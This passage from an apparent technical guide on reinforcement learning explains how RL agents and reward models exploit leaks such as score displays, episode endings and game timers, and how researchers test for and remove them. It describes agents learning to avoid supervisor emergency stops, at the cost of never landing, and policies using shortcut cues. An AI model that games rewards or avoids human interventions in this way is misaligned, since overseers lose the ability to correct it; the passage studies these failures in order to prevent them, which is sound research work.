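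If all episodes have the same length, b doesn't matter, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. If the agent can end an episode early, a large positive b favors prolonging the episode and a large negative b favors ending it. The policy then depends on b, even though the judges have given no information about it. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* notes that the learning problem doesn't determine the offset of the rewards, and normalizes them to an average of zero. This is harmless when episode length is fixed, but could easily create the wrong incentive when the agent can change it.

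The same 2017 paper also removed variable-length episodes, though mainly because their endings can reveal what the learner should avoid. In the standard robot tasks, an episode ends when certain measurements leave a permitted range, for instance when the robot falls. The researchers let the episode continue and added a penalty for leaving the range to the true reward, which the learner never received directly. A synthetic judge would take the penalty into account, so the learner had to discover that falling was bad from the judge's comparisons, which were what the experiment was meant to test.

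The Atari emulator still reset after a game over, but the agent received no end signals, so it experienced one endless game in which dying led back to the opening screen. The synthetic judge penalised game endings in every game except Pong, presumably because a game of Pong ends when either player reaches 21 points, so an ending can be a win.

Agents could still learn without the leak. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, although the researchers did only one run per task with human judges. The change may also have made new goals possible. In less than an hour, the researchers used 900 comparisons to teach Hopper to do backflips and land upright. The standard task would almost certainly have treated a backflip as a fall because the robot turns upside down.

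### Curiosity without the end signal

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) trains agents on curiosity alone, without demonstrations or judges. A network predicts the features of the next observation, and the agent's reward is the squared error of that prediction, so the agent seeks out situations the network can't yet predict. Because a squared error is never negative, this reward has the same survival bias as −log(1 − D). If the learner also set the value after death to zero, the agent would have an incentive to stay alive even if it had none to explore.

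An agent that gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays alive can score highly in Breakout, because a longer game usually means more broken bricks. The researchers therefore removed the end-of-episode signal and always bootstrapped from the next observation. This made death an ordinary transition, which the agent should avoid only if what follows is boring.

The agents still learned to avoid dying, because dying reset them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated during play, while a reset brings back the familiar full wall. With the better of the two main feature types, curious agents collected more game points than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

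Those scores are better evidence for curiosity than scores obtained with the end signal would be. They still depend on the games' design, because an agent that dies must replay familiar scenes. In a game that put the player somewhere new after each death, the same agent might learn to die often. But that incentive would come from the agent's experience of the game, not from the training code, which supplies the zero in the target.

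### Emergency stops as endings

People who supervise robots often have an emergency stop, which ends the episode for reasons the environment's designer never specified. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) found that marking such stops as terminations taught a policy to avoid them, even with no penalty for a stop, but lowered its success rate. The experiment used Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land gently. A trained optimal policy took the place of the human supervisor and stopped the episode when the learner's action was worse than its own by more than a set margin.

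The learner began as an imperfect copy of the expert, and its training objective rewarded it for staying close to this initial policy. With the usual reward of −1 per stop set to zero, the policy should have stayed roughly the same. Instead, its success rate collapsed. The paper shows this in a learning curve but gives no percentage. Success meant a score of at least 200 with the supervisor absent.

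With no penalty, the target at a stop is 0 if the stop counts as a termination and γV(s′) if it counts as a truncation. The policy avoided stops, so its estimate of V(s′) was presumably positive, which made a stop look like a loss. If the estimate had been negative, the same zero would have encouraged the policy to seek stops. Engineers who set the penalty for a stop to zero may therefore believe they have removed the incentive, even though the ending still creates one.

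Avoiding stops is also a poor substitute for the task. In another experiment from the same paper, the supervisor intervened only when the lander was descending too fast near the ground. A method that only avoided interventions learned to stay away from the ground altogether, so it never landed.

### Fixed-length episodes and their cost

The most thorough remedy is to run every episode for the same number of steps, whatever the agent does. The agent that finishes at step 10 then continues to step 100, and with D fixed at 0.5 it earns 69 like any other, so a constant reward no longer favours any behaviour. To score well, a reward model has to distinguish a standing robot from a fallen one, because both now keep earning predicted reward until the end. The cut-off is a time limit, so the earlier advice on time limits also applies to it.

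Some tasks, such as the running robot HalfCheetah, already have a fixed length. For others, seals, a companion project to the imitation library, provides fixed-length versions. The imitation library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, a related adversarial method or preference learning on episodes of varying length. It allows behavioural cloning, which learns from individual steps and so can't exploit the timing of episode endings.

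The remedy, giving every episode the same length, slows training. Ending episodes early removes the part where the outcome is already settled, so more of the data comes from moments when the agent's actions still matter. Suppose an untrained robot falls after 50 steps and can't get up. A million steps of training contain 20,000 attempts if episodes end at the fall. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, they contain only 1,000 attempts, and 95% of the data comes from after the fall.

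*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) measured how much full-length episodes can harm learning. Its agents followed written instructions in a grid world, such as going to a yellow key. Normally the environment would end the episode when the agent succeeded, but this would have revealed the goal. The researchers instead gave the agent a Done action that ended the episode, and added it to the end of every expert demonstration. They compared this with running each training episode to the step limit.

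| Task | Success when the agent can end the episode | Success with full-length episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 99.7% | 63.8% |
| Pick up an object in a given place | 99.2% | 47.3% |
| Put one object next to another | 99.6% | 15.9% |

Żołna and colleagues attribute the benefit to richer data, since shorter episodes allow more attempts in the same number of steps. But they stopped training after 48 hours, so a method that only needed more time would count as a failure. Their discriminator judged whole episodes, and the extra steps after the solution may have made this harder. The drop could be much smaller for a method that judges individual steps.

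The Done action is an attractive alternative because the agent has to learn from the demonstrations when a task is complete, rather than getting this from the environment. It also avoids survival bias here, since the agent gets a single reward at the end and can't accumulate more by waiting. It suits tasks with a clear finish, unlike hopping, where a robot would need fixed-length episodes or some other way to handle falls.

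According to the imitation documentation, variable-length episodes are acceptable in a few situations. Researchers may need them to study the bias itself, or to check that a program still runs on such tasks. They are also acceptable when the ending reveals something trivial and the goal is complex. Suppose a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if it falls over. The robot can learn from the ending to stay upright, which helps, but it still has to learn nearly everything about the cube from the demonstrations or judgements. Ending the episode at a fall can then save a lot of training time without making the result meaningless, though the documentation says researchers should disclose this prominently.

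## Testing for a leak and removing it

A display can contain enough information to earn a high score even if ordinary agents don't rely on it. Separate experiments are therefore needed to show that the information is there and that a particular agent uses it.

### Sufficient information and actual use

Suppose the right move in a game depends on a number x, which the agent can work out from the scene or read off a display. The agent computes a × (scene value) + b × (display value), then moves right if the result is positive and left if it is negative. In training, both values equal x, so any agent whose a and b add up to 1 plays perfectly. The table shows what three such agents compute if someone changes the display after training.

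| Agent | Normal play | Display covered, so it reads as 0 | Display shows −x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the scene (a = 1, b = 0) | x | x | x |
| Uses both (a = 0.4, b = 0.6) | x | 0.4x | −0.2x |
| Uses only the display (a = 0, b = 1) | x | 0 | −x |

Training an agent on the display alone gives the agent in the last row. If it does well, the display is sufficient, as Song and colleagues showed for Sonic's scoreboard. But this test doesn't measure a and b in an agent that can also see the scene. As in Sonic, the result must also be compared with that of an agent trained on a black screen.

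An agent trained with the display covered has to rely on the rest of the screen. Comparing it on new levels with an agent trained on the full screen tests whether the visible display made the policy generalise worse. If the two perform equally well, the full-screen agent may have ignored the display, or the agent trained without it may have found a substitute, such as clouds that scroll as the player advances. If the agent trained without the display does better, researchers still need to compare it with one trained with an equally large rectangle covered elsewhere, because hiding any part of the picture might reduce overfitting a little.

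To find out whether a particular trained agent uses the display, and not only whether the display is sufficient, a researcher has to change the displayed value during play and leave the game untouched, as Atrey and colleagues did with the score in Amidar. Showing false values can reveal more than covering the display. In the table, the agent that uses both sources still moves the right way when the display is covered, because 0.4x has the same sign as x, but it moves the wrong way when the display shows −x.

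The false digits should look normal, such as a score copied from another moment of play and drawn consistently across the four stacked frames. As in Amidar, the test also needs a control that alters a different patch of the screen. It also helps to redraw the digits in recorded frames and count how often the agent's chosen action changes. Live play with false digits then shows whether those changes reduce the points it earns. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes would work poorly on agents with a memory, presumably because these agents can remember what they saw before the change.

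Reward models are easier to test because their output is a predicted reward. In Seaquest, one could show the model a torpedo hitting a shark while the score stays frozen, and then the score changing when nothing has been hit. A model that relies on the display will predict no reward for the hit and a reward for the change in score. Michaud and colleagues ran a simpler test in which they removed the score altogether. Based on the results, they recommended removing the display whenever researchers test reward learning on Atari games.

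### Constant rewards as a test of endings

To test whether an agent can learn from episode endings alone, a researcher can replace the reward with a constant and see whether the true score still rises. This takes two runs, one with a reward of 1 per step, which favors longer episodes, and one with −1, which favors shorter ones. If the true score rises well above that of a random policy in either run, the endings alone can teach part of the task.

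The score from the better constant should then replace the random policy's score as the baseline for any method meant to learn the reward. Suppose a random policy scores close to 0, a constant reward gives 1,000, the new method 1,500 and the expert 3,000. The episode endings account for the first 1,000 points, so the new method has closed only a quarter of the remaining gap to the expert, rather than the half measured from the random policy's score. These proportions are realistic, since Kostrikov and colleagues' one-legged robot reached about a third of the expert's score on a constant reward.

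Training with the reward set to zero checks the training program. Every policy then has the same return, however its episodes end, so the true score should not rise. If it does, something else in the objective is acting as a reward. For example, some algorithms add a bonus at each step for unpredictable actions, measured by their entropy. An agent that chooses evenly among 18 actions has an entropy of ln 18, or 2.89. With a weight of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the discounted bonus over an endless episode is 0.01 × 2.89 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.89. Termination stops the bonus, so the agent has a small incentive to survive even though the reward is zero.

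These runs show what a policy could learn from episode endings, but not whether a particular learned reward depends on them. One test is to train a new policy on the same learned reward with fixed-length episodes, which the policy can't prolong or shorten. If the true score collapses, much of the earlier performance probably came from the endings. But longer episodes also slow learning, so the test needs a control policy trained on the true reward under the same conditions.

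For games that have to restart, seals includes an add-on that resets the game automatically and never reports the end of an episode to the learner. When a game ends, the add-on saves its final observation separately and returns the first observation of the next game instead. The learner then receives the games as one endless episode, as did the Atari agents trained on human preferences or curiosity.

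### What saliency maps can and cannot show

Saliency maps need no retraining and no access to the game's code, so researchers often use them first. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made their maps by blurring, as Michaud and colleagues later did for reward models. Let u be the list of numbers, one per action, from which the network computes its action probabilities, and u′ the same list after blurring the picture around one point. The saliency of the point is then

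S = ½‖u − u′‖²

or half the sum of the squared changes. They also made a separate map for the value estimate. This helps with displays, because a score that is bright only on the value map helps the network predict future reward but has little direct influence on the agent's actions.

A bright region on the policy map doesn't always influence the actions. If blurring the score adds 3 to each of six logits, S is ½ × 6 × 9 = 27, but the action probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between the logits. The map can also miss a region that the network uses. If a score and a timer contain the same information and the network can use either one, blurring one at a time changes little, so both look unimportant.

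Greydanus and colleagues created a leak on purpose to see whether their saliency maps would reveal it. At the top of each frame they added "hint pixels" that encoded the action a strong expert was most likely to choose. They then trained agents to predict the expert's actions from these frames, and trained control agents the same way but with random values in the hint pixels. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level in all three games. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed a clear difference.

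A high score and normal-looking play are therefore poor evidence that an agent isn't using a leak. The experiment is weaker evidence of how well maps find real leaks, because this one was unusually easy to find. The researchers knew where to look, the hints showed the correct action outright, and the agents were copying an expert instead of learning from reward. A score display reveals the correct action much less directly, so the agent may combine it with the rest of the scene. Scrambling the hints during play would also expose an agent that follows them, since its moves would get worse immediately.

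Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, first without saliency maps and then with them. Without the maps, 15 students thought the agent with real hints had the more robust strategy, and 11 chose the control agent. With the maps, 8 chose the agent with real hints and 18 chose the control agent. The maps probably helped, but everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may have come from watching twice. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the control agent.

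Researchers have often treated saliency maps as explanations. Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents' behaviour, with 46 such claims in total. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three of the 46 had further experimental support. For one of those three, the support was more saliency maps from additional runs. For the other two, researchers changed the picture to see how the agent responded. The survey dates from 2019, and practice may have improved since.

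Experiments by Atrey and colleagues show how such explanations can fail. In Breakout, saliency maps often highlight the gap where an agent has started to tunnel through the wall, which suggests that the agent aims for tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways, with the tunnel intact. If the explanation were right, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong, but it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. The agent's output apparently depended on the tunnel's position on the screen as well as on the tunnel itself.

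In Amidar, enemies close to the player seemed brighter on the saliency maps. For one of the five enemies, the correlation between distance and saliency was −0.275 in ordinary play, which fits that impression. When the researchers intervened to move the enemies, the correlation weakened to −0.028, so the original correlation probably came from something else that changed as the enemy approached.

A saliency map can also look reassuring when the agent is taking a shortcut. Blüml and colleagues point out that maps of PPO agents playing Pong highlight the ball and both paddles. But these agents use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, and the maps don't show this because they don't indicate how the network uses each object. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore possible explanations, not to confirm them. A bright patch over a score display is a good reason to run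 the test with false digits, but it can't replace that test.

### Gauges that an agent needs

Covering the whole HUD with a black rectangle removes the score but may also remove information the agent needs to play. Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021) give an example from Seaquest in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. As it plays, their network produces two masks with values between 0 and 1, one for the policy and one for the value estimate. It multiplies its internal features by these masks, so features where a mask is close to 0 have little effect on the corresponding output.

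In one sequence, the policy mask highlighted the oxygen gauge and the agent chose to go up. The submarine reached the surface, the gauge refilled, and the highlight disappeared. The mask for the value estimate also covered the gauge. As the oxygen ran down, the highlighted area shrank and the estimated value fell. A good player would look at the gauge when the tank is nearly empty, though for the reasons above, a few frames from a map don't prove that the agent was doing the same.

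A rough calculation shows what an agent could lose without the gauge. Suppose a full tank lasts 900 decisions and the trip to the surface takes 40, so the agent has to start up within 860 decisions. With the gauge, it can wait until then. Without the gauge, an agent with no memory can't tell how long it has been underwater, unless something else in the scene gives it away. It can do little better than start up with a fixed probability h at each decision. To keep the risk of running out of air at 1% per dive, it needs

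(1 − h)⁸⁶⁰ = 0.01

This gives an h of about 0.0053 and an average dive of 187 decisions, so the agent surfaces four to five times as often as necessary. Blüml and colleagues note that the player also loses a diver when surfacing with fewer than six on board.

It is therefore better to cover only the parts of the HUD that leak. An add-on in seals covers rectangles that the user specifies, such as the areas showing the score or the number of enemy ships, but someone still has to choose them for each game. *OCAtari* (2023) could make this easier. It lists the objects on the screen with their positions, separates those that matter for play from those that belong to the HUD, and can record a value for objects such as scores and oxygen bars. A program could use these positions to cover the score and leave the oxygen bar visible.

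When a reward model supplies the reward, it doesn't have to receive the same picture as the policy. If a gauge, such as an oxygen meter, might let the reward model predict the judges' answers without learning to assess the play, the researcher can hide it from the reward model and leave it visible to the policy. The drawback is that the reward model then can't learn to penalise low oxygen, even if the judges care about it.

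### Removing displays from large video collections

In Atari games the score stays in the same place, so a fixed rectangle is enough to cover it. But developers also want to train world models on internet videos, which show many games with different layouts. Shen, Jin and Chen (2026), in *Game2World Engine*, tested whether removing the HUD makes these videos better for training. They took 5,442 clips without a HUD and made a second version of each by adding HUD elements copied from real games. They trained the same small text-to-video model on each set and scored its output with VideoReward, an automatic measure of video quality.

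| VideoReward score | Trained with HUD | Trained without HUD | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | −0.661 | −0.643 | +2.7% |
| Motion quality | −0.367 | −0.298 | +18.8% |
| Match to the text | 1.018 | 1.008 | −1.0% |
| Overall | −0.009 | 0.068 | +6.83% |

The overall gain of 6.83% matches the average of the three percentages above it. It can't be the percentage change in the overall score, which moved from just below zero to just above it. Percentages also mean little on a scale that includes zero. Adding 1 to every score would leave the differences between videos unchanged, but would reduce the gain in motion quality from 18.8% to 10.9%. The table suggests that the videos improved, mostly in how things move, but it doesn't show how large the improvement is in practice.

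Shen and colleagues also trained GameCleaner, a model that removes HUDs, on 96,000 pairs of clips with artificial overlays. In November 2026, Qazi and colleagues compared it with GameScrub, a later tool they had trained on real recordings. In real clips, GameCleaner removed 59.07% of the HUD elements and GameScrub removed 90.06%. Qazi and colleagues did not include the version of GameCleaner that also receives a clean reference image. That version removed about 85% in Shen and colleagues' own tests, but a clean image is rarely available for ordinary recordings.

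GameScrub has a higher removal rate but does more damage to the rest of the picture, because it redraws the whole frame. It scored 92.3 out of 100 for preserving the background, compared with 99.9 for GameCleaner. About 30% of GameScrub's successful removals left a visible flaw where the element had been. GameScrub takes about 27 seconds to clean a five-second clip on one high-end graphics processor, or 5.4 processor-hours per hour of video.

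Both papers measure video quality and HUD removal, not reward leaks. Shen and colleagues used the text-to-video model, without actions or rewards, as a stand-in for a world model, and Qazi and colleagues did not test how their cleaned videos affect a world model. A video can look clean and still leak the reward. If removing the score leaves a faint smudge that changes whenever the digits would have changed, a reward model can learn to detect those changes, because it never needed to read the digits. Before using cleaned videos for reward learning, one could train a small network to predict changes in score from the cleaned patch alone. If it does much better than a network that sees a nearby patch of scenery of the same size, the leak is probably still there.

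### Surface cues in the agents of 2025

An agent can rely on other surface cues even after the score is removed. Blüml and colleagues tested 32 changes to 17 Atari games, without retraining the agents, and found that recent agents still rely heavily on such cues. The table gives typical scores before and after four of the changes for PPO, for IMPALA (the type of agent that coped best overall), and for non-expert human players.

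| Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong: the opponent stops after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |

Boxing is the clearest case of agents relying on a surface cue, because only a colour has changed. The trained agents went from near-perfect scores to roughly a draw. Most of them see the game in greyscale, so the red boxer has a brightness they never saw in training, and they may no longer recognise which boxer is theirs. In Seaquest, the agents' failure may have less to do with appearance. With no enemies to shoot, a player has to earn points by rescuing divers, and the agents had probably learned to do little except shoot.

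None of the 32 changes altered the displayed score, the number of lives or a timer, although two altered how many points the player gets for certain events. The full collection has more than 224 variants, and the untested ones include versions of several games with unlimited lives or unlimited time, and a version of Seaquest in which the oxygen bar always stays full. These variants change the game as well as the display, so a drop in score would not show which change caused it. A version of Frostbite that only recolours the on-screen display would be a better test, though a recoloured score still shows the correct number.

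Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of the raw picture. Changes in colour had very little effect on these agents, but most gameplay changes still hurt their performance. Cleaning up the observation therefore removes some shortcuts, but an agent can also learn shortcuts from objects that any player has to see.

### Signals, remedies and costs

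Most of these signals have a legitimate use in at least some tasks, so nearly every remedy has a cost.

| Signal | What it gives away | What the agent may need it for | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score display | The reward for a recent step, and progress through the game | Rarely anything, though in Breakout only the score distinguishes the second wall from the first | Cover it in all the data, for the reward model and usually for the policy | A separate mask for each game, and trouble if the masks don't line up |
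| Life counter on the screen | That the player has just lost a life | Deciding how much risk to take | Hide it from the reward model and leave it visible to the policy | The reward model can't take the remaining lives into account |
| Lost life treated as an episode ending | Which events count as failures | Nothing in the game itself, but it can speed up learning | End episodes only at game over, which is a single setting in Stable-Baselines3 | Slower or less stable learning in some games |
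| Timer drawn by the game | Progress through a level that always unfolds the same way | Meeting a deadline that is part of the task | Keep it if there is a real deadline, otherwise cover it and vary the levels | An agent without it can't pace itself |
| Oxygen, fuel and similar gauges | Sometimes the reward itself, as with the speedometer in Enduro | Knowing when to surface or refuel | Cover only the gauges that track the reward, or hide them only from the reward model | Someone has to judge each gauge, and some leaks may remain |
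| Step limit set by the software | Nothing while it is hidden, but it gives identical observations different values | Using the remaining time well, if the limit is part of the task | Add the remaining time to the observation, or bootstrap at the cut-off if the limit is only for training | A visible clock invites last-second tricks, and bootstrapping needs a reliable value estimate |
| Episodes that end on success or failure | Whether to prolong the episode or finish it | Nothing, but early endings avoid wasted steps | Fixed-length episodes | Far fewer attempts for the same amount of training |
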